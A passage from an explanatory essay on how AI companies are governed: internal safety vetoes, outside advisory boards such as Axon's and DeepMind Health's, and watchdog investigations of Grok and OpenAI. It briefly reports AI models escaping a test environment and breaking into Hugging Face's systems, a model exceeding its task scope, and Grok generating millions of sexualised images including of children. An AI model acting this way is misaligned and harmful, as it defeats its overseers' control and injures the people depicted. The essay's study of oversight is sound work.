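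Critics disagreed about how much the terms were worth. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the original plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Both views can be right, because the attorneys general obtained real legal commitments, but those commitments don't show whether the committee will use its power to stop a launch worth billions a week before release.

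The chief executive also has a great deal of say over the rules. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but the leadership decides whether to adopt them, as it does with releases, unless the board steps in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, requires material updates of that document to go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and puts the legal department in charge of the process. An executive who expects the current rules to block a release could therefore try to change them first.

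### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. If both must agree, the officer has something close to a veto. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took the post that year. As a founder, he is much harder to push aside than an ordinary compliance officer, but he also has far more money at stake in a successful launch.

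The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority, but they do not rule on releases. They have no financial stake in the company, though a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without their consent.

A company can still drop the promise its officers are supposed to enforce. Anthropic had pledged to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (2026), it walked the pledge back in February 2026, arguing that the world would be less safe if one developer stopped while its rivals continued.

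Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework names three that might approve the company's response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The power to approve implies that a council could also refuse, but the framework does not specify what would happen then or whether an executive could overrule the refusal. The councils might therefore have a real veto or might only be consulted.

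### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to do this without anyone's permission. Five days later Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign. The threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. If the board had held out, it might have kept control of an organisation with almost no staff. The board had also given employees almost no explanation for firing Altman, which made it easy for them to side with him.

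The dispute was about trust in the chief executive, not a particular release, so it is weak evidence of how a safety veto would have fared. It does show how dependent a board is on the people it supervises, because directors cannot veto a release they don't know about. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

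A month after the crisis, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes a hierarchy in which the board had the final word on safety, but the chief executive it had just failed to remove appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group.

Weissman's complaint about the nonprofit looks slightly different given that its directors had once tried to impose their will on the business and failed. A board that wants its veto to hold up in a dispute needs reasons it can give in public and some staff support beforehand. OpenAI's later terms with the attorneys general help with neither, although they give officials outside the company a reason to pay attention.

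### Testing GPT-4o in a week

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and that staff had been invited to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In its published assessment, the company later rated the model's risk no higher than medium, so more time might not have changed the decision. But if the testers had found something ambiguous, they would have had almost no chance of delaying the release. They could have asked for another week, but the people deciding had already planned the launch party. The release date left the testers so little time to object that nobody had to overrule them.

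### The August 2026 slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI did not find out for a week, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI then paused some training of its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security.

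OpenAI's next problem was Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the slowdown may be the first public case of a frontier developer holding back a model specifically because of its cyberattack capabilities.

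Under its framework, OpenAI had committed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. That is defensible, because it had not yet established that Astra was Critical and had already set stricter controls. However, in 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models got this far. In August 2026 it was still planning the revision, so it was deciding what the standard should be at the same time as whether Astra could meet it.

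In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported that the slowdown had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Its largest planned training run of this kind was on hold. Monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. In one set of tests, Astra had refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

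The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not named the person who decided on the slowdown. Under the framework it should have been Altman or someone he designated, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The group may have recommended the slowdown, the board's committee may have insisted on it, or Altman may have wanted it from the start. Anyone who wants to copy the arrangement needs to know which of these happened, especially since OpenAI had reportedly just broken up its Preparedness team, which the company denies. The episode shows that the leadership was willing to slow down, but not that any reviewer could have forced it to.

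OpenAI's leadership also had its own reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of the company's researchers would have left otherwise. Several senior safety staff had already gone, and in November 2023 the threat of mass resignation had defeated the board. If Freedman is right, a milder version of that threat helped to slow a model down, which suggests that researchers have a sort of informal veto that isn't written into any framework. It works only while they are hard to replace and broadly agree with one another.

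A smaller measure from the August changes may be more useful to other companies. When OpenAI's monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They do not have to prove that the danger is real or persuade an executive first. The rule does not cover decisions to release a model, but a company could apply the same approach to those, so that an unresolved safety question delays the launch by default.

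At the end of September OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that the model had failed to stay within the scope of its tasks. The delay is better evidence that internal objections can stop a release, even though OpenAI's published rules allowed those researchers only to advise, not to veto.

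### Should reviewers have a veto?

The main argument for a veto is that companies tend to override advice to meet a launch date, as the interviews by Ali and colleagues suggested. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, argues that no frontier developer should have the final say on its own releases, because the consequences of a mistake would fall on everyone else. An internal veto doesn't meet that objection, since the company can still abolish it, but it at least means that someone other than the person who wants the launch judges the risk.

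A veto also changes how colleagues treat the reviewer. Product teams have good reason to tell an adviser about a problem early, while it is easier to fix. They have less reason to confide in someone who can cancel their project, and may show her only finished work with tidy results. A reviewer in that position may object to everything, because people will blame her for a disaster but not for a product that never appeared. Or she may never use her veto because no case seems serious enough to justify the conflict. The Next Web raises a related worry that central safety teams can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them.

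Stopping a release can also do harm. OpenAI argued that models with strong hacking skills should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and a delay keeps that help from defenders too. Competition makes the decision harder, since a rival may release something similar a month later. OpenAI's framework says it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Every developer can argue that stopping alone would achieve nothing, so the argument supports a rule that binds all developers more than it supports any one of them giving up its veto.

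For most products, a recommendation that managers must answer in writing is probably enough. It takes little effort, and reviewers can use it often without antagonizing colleagues. A veto makes sense for a short list of harms that the company defines before testing begins. At the clinic software company, the rule might be that the double-booking feature cannot launch if patients from the poorest postcodes are more than twice as likely to be double-booked as those from the richest. Only the chief executive could lift the block, in a signed note that also goes to the board.

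A frontier developer needs something stronger for its most dangerous models, because the chief executive is often the person most committed to the release. For those models, people whom the chief executive cannot appoint or dismiss should hold the veto, and only the board should be able to override it. The directors would also need to hear directly from the testers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes close to this in its formal design. Someone judging such a committee should ask when it last delayed a release. If it never has, they should ask for a list of the recommendations that executives rejected, and whether the committee saw them before or after the launch.

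## Setting up an outside advisory board, and what happens when its advice is refused

A company can also set up an outside advisory board and keep every decision for itself, which is a smaller concession than an internal veto. Because board members' careers don't depend on the company, they can tell a chief executive things that employees would hesitate to say. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, identify five choices in designing such a board: its remit, legal form, members, decision rules and resources. They reason from a handful of examples and think no single design suits every company. Many of the choices trade some independence for influence, or the reverse.

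### What to ask the board to do

Schuett and colleagues list six possible jobs for a board. It could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess particular risks, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret the company's ethics principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers.

A board has the most influence when it oversees releases, because the company has to make a decision and the board can advise it beforehand. This also ties the board to the launch schedule. A board that reviews general risk management and picks its own topics is more independent, but managers can easily put off acting on findings that don't concern a particular product. If the board helps with risk assessments, product teams may check less carefully because they expect it to catch problems. Whistleblowers will go to the board only if they believe it is independent of management.

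Who sets the board's agenda probably matters more than which of these jobs the board has. The clinic software company could appoint three doctors and a patients' advocate, consult them every quarter about its privacy notice, and never mention double-booking. To prevent this, the remit could require the company to tell the board about any feature that changes who gets an appointment.

### Legal form and decision rules: Meta's Oversight Board

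A board of employees hears more of what is going on, but managers can dissolve it whenever they like. An outside board can be a separate legal entity with a contract, which helps keep it independent and is almost the only way to make its decisions binding. However, outsiders take longer to learn how the company works, and few companies will sign such a contract.

Meta pays into a trust, which funds a limited liability company that hires the members of the Oversight Board. In 2023 the board had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year. Members worked part-time, reportedly for six-figure pay, and served three-year terms, renewable twice. Meta funded the trust several years ahead, so it could not respond to an unwelcome ruling by stopping the next payment. However, Meta chose the trustees, who formally appoint the members, though a committee of the board proposes new members.

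Meta gave up fairly little by letting the board bind it only on individual posts, since restoring one post is a very small concession, while a new policy could affect millions. A similar board at the clinic software company could order a clinic to stop double-booking a particular patient, but could only suggest that the company withdraw the feature. Even if the company defies a binding ruling, the worst legal consequence it faces is liability for breach of contract.

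Voting and meeting rules can also weaken a board. If it needs a large majority to adopt advice, or can meet only when the company calls a meeting, it may be unable to give advice when a launch is a week away. Being able to call its own emergency meetings makes a board more independent and more influential. If the board's decisions are binding, the contract could let the company's directors override one only by a majority as large as the board's.

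### Choosing members: Google's nine-day council

Well-known senior people make an advisory board more influential because executives are more likely to listen to them, but they have less time. To keep the board independent, Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose the first members and that the board choose their successors. The company should not be able to remove members because of what they decide.

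The first appointments to an outside board can go wrong quickly, as they did at Google. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The council was to meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, soon declined to serve. On 1 April, thousands of employees circulated a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people and immigration, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. HealthExec's *Google dissolves AI ethics board just 9 days after its creation* adds that the appointment of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, reopened an argument about military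 uses of Google's AI.

Google ended the council on 4 April. It said the council could not function as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

A selection committee might have spotted the trouble earlier, and Google could have published the proposed names for comment before appointing anyone. But the employees who signed the petition disagreed with Google about who should have a say in AI ethics at all, and no appointment procedure would have settled that. A company that wants a politically mixed board has to defend its choices to its own staff. Otherwise the members will struggle even to get information, since much of it comes from employees willing to talk to them.

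### Money, information and publication: DeepMind Health's panel

A company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage. It can also delay information, leave things out, or bury the important part in a long document. Schuett and colleagues recommend funding the board indirectly and giving it several sources of information, including a few trusted employees.

DeepMind Health, a unit of Google's AI company DeepMind, set up a panel of nine Independent Reviewers in 2016. The unit made Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients with acute kidney injury. *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, as saying the company had chosen people "who could be angry and critical". The reviewers signed no confidentiality agreements. They could look at anything except confidential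 patient data, and they could hire their own experts at DeepMind's expense. Their only real duty was to publish an annual report.

The panel's chair, Huppert, recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that the panel used this freedom to hire a security firm, which examined everything from the code to the data centre. The panel published the results in full, including some minor flaws. It also commissioned a legal opinion on a disputed agreement under which the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had shared patient records with DeepMind. The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had only processed data on the hospitals' behalf. Britain's data protection regulator later agreed, and ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law.

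DeepMind acted on some of the panel's advice. In 2017 the reviewers asked it to publish its contracts with public bodies, and by the following year it had put new hospital contracts on its website. But in June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) complained that an explanation of the unit's relationship with Google was as conspicuously absent as a year earlier. This omission was important because the public's main worry had been that Google would get hold of patients' data.

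The panel's freedom to publish also made it harder to find out about Google. Huppert writes that the reviewers could not be told about matters at Alphabet, Google's parent company, because they had signed no confidentiality agreements. People who may publish everything will probably always be told less. A board could reduce the problem by letting one or two members sign agreements for specific subjects, as long as those members can tell the others that they have signed.

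In other respects the panel was less independent than it looked. Members were unpaid at first, to show their independence, but they warned that this could not last as the work grew and proposed £6,157 a year each. DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say on new appointments, and the company asked for five working days' notice of anything the panel published outside the annual report. The panel agreed to both terms.

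DeepMind announced on 13 November 2018 that the health unit would move to Google and the panel would end, Research Professional News reported. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* explained that the panel had been a governance structure for a British entity and the unit would now be part of a global one. That explains why the panel needed to change, but a wider remit would have called for more scrutiny. According to Huppert, neither of the groups that took over the work used an equivalent arrangement.

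Huppert calls the results "a mixed bag". He thinks the panel improved how the unit operated but did not last long enough to earn public trust, and that journalists who were used to sanitised reports took its criticisms as hints of something worse. None of the panel's powers protected it from a reorganisation. A contract that bound whoever took over the unit, with money set aside for several years, might have protected it.

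### Axon: advice followed, then bypassed

Axon makes Tasers and most of the body cameras that American police wear. Its AI ethics board met formally twice a year, and members could earn up to $15,000 for attending both times. The Policing Project at New York University supplied the board with staff and drafted its reports. The project's founder, Barry Friedman, chaired the board.

In its first report, in 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, accepted this, and Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes him as saying at the time that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns" and had technical limitations. Members also credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. The board did influence Axon, though it is easier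 for a company to give up a technology that doesn't work well yet.

Axon's AI ethics board spent more than a year on a proposal to let police try a drone carrying a Taser, only where an officer might otherwise use a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even this limited pilot, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The board also set out the controls Axon would need if the company went ahead anyway.

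Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced a much bigger plan, to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Smith argued that the drone could save lives and that the idea should be part of the public discussion about school safety (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). He rejected the charge that he was exploiting the shooting.

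Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June. Sources give the board's size as 11, 12 or 13, but 11 must be too low because 12 members had voted on the pilot. Axon paused the Taser drone project the same day. According to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith said he had meant to "initiate a conversation".

Axon continued to explore the idea after the pause. In April 2023 it described robots with "less-lethal" weapons as an early concept, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That September it told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone in research and development but had nothing for sale. In November 2026, according to Roebuck (2026), in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*, it made a $1.2 billion deal to become the only seller of Skydio's drones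 to police in the United States and Canada. If Axon ever finishes an armed drone, it will already have police departments as drone customers.

Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon cameras worn by about 50 officers. The software looked for roughly 7,000 people on two watch lists, and staff reviewed any matches later at the station. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate, Sentinel Colorado reported. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Friedman wanted the company to publish its evaluations and thought elected officials, rather than police and a supplier, should decide whether to run such a trial.

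So the board's best-known success lasted six years. It had objected to face recognition as it stood in 2019, and Axon was entitled to reconsider as the technology improved. But by then the board no longer existed to judge the improvement in public.

### OpenAI's wellbeing council and adult mode

OpenAI introduced a council of outside advisers on 14 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members would advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, while OpenAI remained responsible for its decisions. The company had already consulted some of them individually about parental controls, including which controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. The announcement did not mention any right to publish advice or to hear about products in advance.

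Hours later, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. He had not warned his employees, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The council had met OpenAI's teams in person the week before, but it is unclear whether anyone mentioned the plan.

In January 2026 the council's eight members unanimously opposed OpenAI's adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that they warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to get access. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". At one point the company's age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults.

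OpenAI kept working on adult mode. In early March it postponed the launch, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems, but said the feature was still coming. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely, saying it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

That reason is close to what the council had said, but the council was not the only critic. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that employees also objected, and that engineers struggled to stop the models from producing illegal scenarios. Some investors thought the feature would make too little profit to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation, and the article suggests this may have been decisive. OpenAI did roughly what its advisers wanted about two months after they objected, but nobody outside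 the company can say how much their advice contributed. It may have mattered mostly by giving employees and investors better arguments. If so, it would have helped to publish the advice in January instead of leaving a newspaper to report it.

### Resigning, and what it costs

Resignation is often the only pressure advisers can apply by themselves. At Axon it worked within a day. Nine respected advisers resigned together, four days after an already controversial announcement, and most of Axon's customers are public bodies that answer to voters.

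The members who resigned wrote that they had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before. This time the company had also broken its commitment to consult them. Nine people resigned but only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had not opposed it in the vote.

But by leaving, they gave up the chance to see a police supplier's plans years before the public could and to warn legislators about them. Axon replaced the board with a council, led by an Axon executive vice-president, that advises on a limited number of products a year. By September 2023 the old board's reports had apparently disappeared from the company's website, and The Markup found no public reports from the new council. The former members did publish a report on the drone in January 2023, arguing among other things that a human should always make the decision to fire. But they were now outside critics,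 and by the time of the Edmonton trial Friedman could only object in the press. Staying might not have achieved more, given how Smith had treated their last advice.

Other advisers had less leverage. Acquisti's refusal embarrassed Google, but the employees' petition was probably the bigger problem because Google needed its employees more than any one adviser. The DeepMind reviewers could not have saved their panel by resigning, since DeepMind was closing it anyway.

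A board can resign en masse only once, so threatening to resign is usually more useful than doing it. The threat is more credible if the members agree early on what would make them leave. They also need a milder response to ordinary disagreements, and the right to publish their advice is the obvious choice. At the clinic software company, the board could show managers its advice on double-booking and publish it five working days later, and the managers would have to reply before the launch. If the managers announced the feature without consulting the board, the members would have a reason to resign that any clinic could understand.

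## Investigating an AI company from outside, without its permission

Most watchdogs never see a company's internal plans, as Axon's advisers did until they resigned. They work from the product, its public output and whatever documents the company chooses to release. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rely on such material, which they consider valuable but insufficient. It rarely reveals the exact conditions of a company's own tests, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. But outsiders can answer some important questions without inside information. In January 2026, for example, anyone could see that Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, would alter a photograph of a stranger to make them appear undressed.

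### Testing a product as a user

A watchdog can open an account and test the product, much as Gender Shades tested face-analysis software. One reproducible failure shows that the product can fail in that way, but not how often it does. If a tester tries forty prompts and publishes only the worst answer, readers can't tell whether ordinary users will ever encounter the fault.

Proving that a product is safe is much harder. Suppose a watchdog asks a medical chatbot 300 typical questions about stroke symptoms and gets no dangerous answers. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). If people ask a million such questions a year, up to 10,000 of the answers could be dangerous.

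Testers also have to try what a determined user would try. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that after X restricted Grok in mid-January, Grok's account on X largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A tester who had retried only the word "bikini" might have concluded that the problem was solved. Because a company can change a model overnight, a published test needs to include the date, the exact prompt and the model version so that others can check it later.

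### Sampling public output: the Grok investigations

To measure how often a product fails, a watchdog needs to collect a large sample of its output. Outsiders can rarely do this with chatbots, because most conversations are private. Grok was an exception because users could reply to anyone's photo on X with an instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. From late December 2025, huge numbers of users asked it to undress women and children in photos. Conger and colleagues, in The New York Times, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

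The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. The campaign group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. Software classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and the group applied that share to the total.

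For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images, the usual 95% margin of sampling error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children, about 23,000, is less precise because it is based on only 101 images in the sample. Its margin is roughly 20%, which gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors could be larger than the sampling error. The software had an F1 score of 95%, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged images that really were sexualised, with *recall*, the share of sexualised images that the software flagged. If both were 95%, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out and the total would be right. But a precision of 91% and a recall of 99% give almost the same score, and the true total would then be about 2.76 million. If those two figures were swapped, it would be about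 3.27 million. The classifier could have shifted the estimate by a quarter of a million images, about eight times the sampling error. For the images of children, people reviewed the images the software flagged and confirmed that the person was clearly under 18. This removed false alarms but could not recover images the software had missed, so that figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

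The centre also used a broad definition, counting any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear, and it did not examine the prompts or the original photos. Three million is therefore not a count of victims, since it could include people who asked for pictures of themselves and people who don't exist. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, gives some indirect evidence about consent. Of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95% were replies, and nearly all of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. But many of the posts were ordinary questions, so this doesn't show how many of the pictures lacked consent.

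The main estimates differ in their dates and definitions:

| Source | Period | Images classified | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec – 8 Jan | 20,000, chosen at random | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65%, about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec – 8 Jan | 525,000, from 1–7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
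| Bouchaud | 25 Dec – 1 Jan | 20,000, not exhaustive | People in minimal attire | 53%, no total estimated |

Bouchaud had Google's Gemini classify the images and then checked 100 by hand. With a margin of error of about ten percentage points, that check would have exposed a very inaccurate classifier but not a slightly biased one. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites researcher Genevieve Oh's count of about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over a single day. Even the cautious newspaper estimate, 1.8 million images in nine days, shows the scale of the problem.

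A sample can also be useless for measuring how common something is, however carefully researchers analyse it. CIR's *Grok'd* examined 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72% related to images of women. That gives some indication of whom abusers target, but the sample can't be used to estimate what share of all requests were abusive, because it left out requests that weren't.

X and its owner xAI, which makes Grok, did not respond to Conger and colleagues. X said publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, three days before AI Forensics published its first figures. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. The next day X limited image generation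 to paying subscribers. AI Forensics criticised this as charging for the capability instead of removing it. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. By 13–14 January, the share of images from Grok's account that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and a day later X said it had taken measures to stop Grok's account from producing intimate images of people.

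The estimate of three million appeared on 22 January, too late to have caused any of this. AI Forensics published early enough to have contributed, but victims and politicians were already complaining loudly, and nobody can separate its effect from theirs. The later figure may still help regulators with open cases who need to show how widespread the images were.

The drop on X also overstates what the restrictions achieved, because they did not cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics and the magazine Wired found much more explicit material. Even on X, 29 of the centre's 101 images of children were still public on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Wired found such deepfakes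 on Grok's website in June. They disappeared soon afterwards. In September, a Canadian child protection group found that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*). A watchdog that measured only the account on X in January would have concluded that the restrictions worked.

### Asking users to donate their data

When a product's output is private, a watchdog can ask users to share what they receive. A patients' group that suspected that the double-booking feature was unfair could ask 200 people from the richest postcodes and 200 from the poorest to record how long they waited. Suppose 10 people from the richest postcodes and 30 from the poorest waited more than an hour. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

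The company could reply that angry patients are more likely to take part, or that clinics in poor areas are busier anyway. The group could deal with much of the first objection by recruiting people before their appointments. The second is harder to answer. Without the clinics' booking records, the group could show that poorer patients wait longer, but not that the software is the reason.

The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch studied Instagram with the help of volunteers, who installed a browser add-on that recorded which posts the app's algorithm showed them. The results suggested that pictures with bare skin were more likely to reach people's feeds. In 2021 Facebook, which owned Instagram, told AlgorithmWatch that this way of collecting data broke its terms of service. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action that it could not afford to fight, and closed the study. Facebook denied that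 it had threatened to sue. It also objected on privacy grounds, which had some basis, because a volunteer can agree to share her own feed but cannot consent for the people whose posts appear in it. But Facebook could have discussed safeguards, such as deleting names before analysis.

### Comparing promises with conduct: The Midas Project and OpenAI

A watchdog can also check whether a company has kept its published promises. A California law, SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking this law.

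The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity risk, which it had not done for any earlier model, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating also required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, which OpenAI apparently did not have. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode,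 read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Public documents could not settle the accusation, because it depended on the meaning of a passage OpenAI had written and on an ability of the model that OpenAI was best placed to test. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project had a stronger case when it argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. OpenAI clarified the rule in the safety report it published with the model. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for models used inside the company.

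The second accusation, in September, was simpler. Under the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May, the company is to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can confirm this by reading the published reports. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. OpenAI had assessed the later models under the Preparedness Framework, but The Midas Project pointed out that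 this framework does not assess loss of control.

This is the stronger of the two cases, but an outsider can prove only that OpenAI did not publish the tiers, not that it never assigned them. A court might have to decide whether assigning them privately would satisfy the law. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only if the state acts. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

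Tracking promises also works best against companies that make precise ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Fortune that the rules companies choose are "totally up to them". A developer that had promised only to "consider" loss of control would have given him much less to complain about. Watchdogs therefore need to criticise vague policies as well as broken ones, or they will encourage companies to be vague.

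### Scoring companies against one another

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. For each indicator of safety, such as whether outsiders tested a model before release, it collects evidence from public documents and a questionnaire. Outside experts read the evidence and award letter grades.

Companies' answers to the 2025 questionnaire can be hard to compare. One question was whether the company had commissioned independent organisations to test its model for dangerous capabilities before release. xAI answered no. OpenAI answered yes and named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI also answered yes, but explained that it intended to share the model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. A count of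 yes answers would put Zhipu level with OpenAI and above xAI, even though xAI's answer was clearer. Expert graders can read Zhipu's explanation and mark it down, but another panel might judge it differently.

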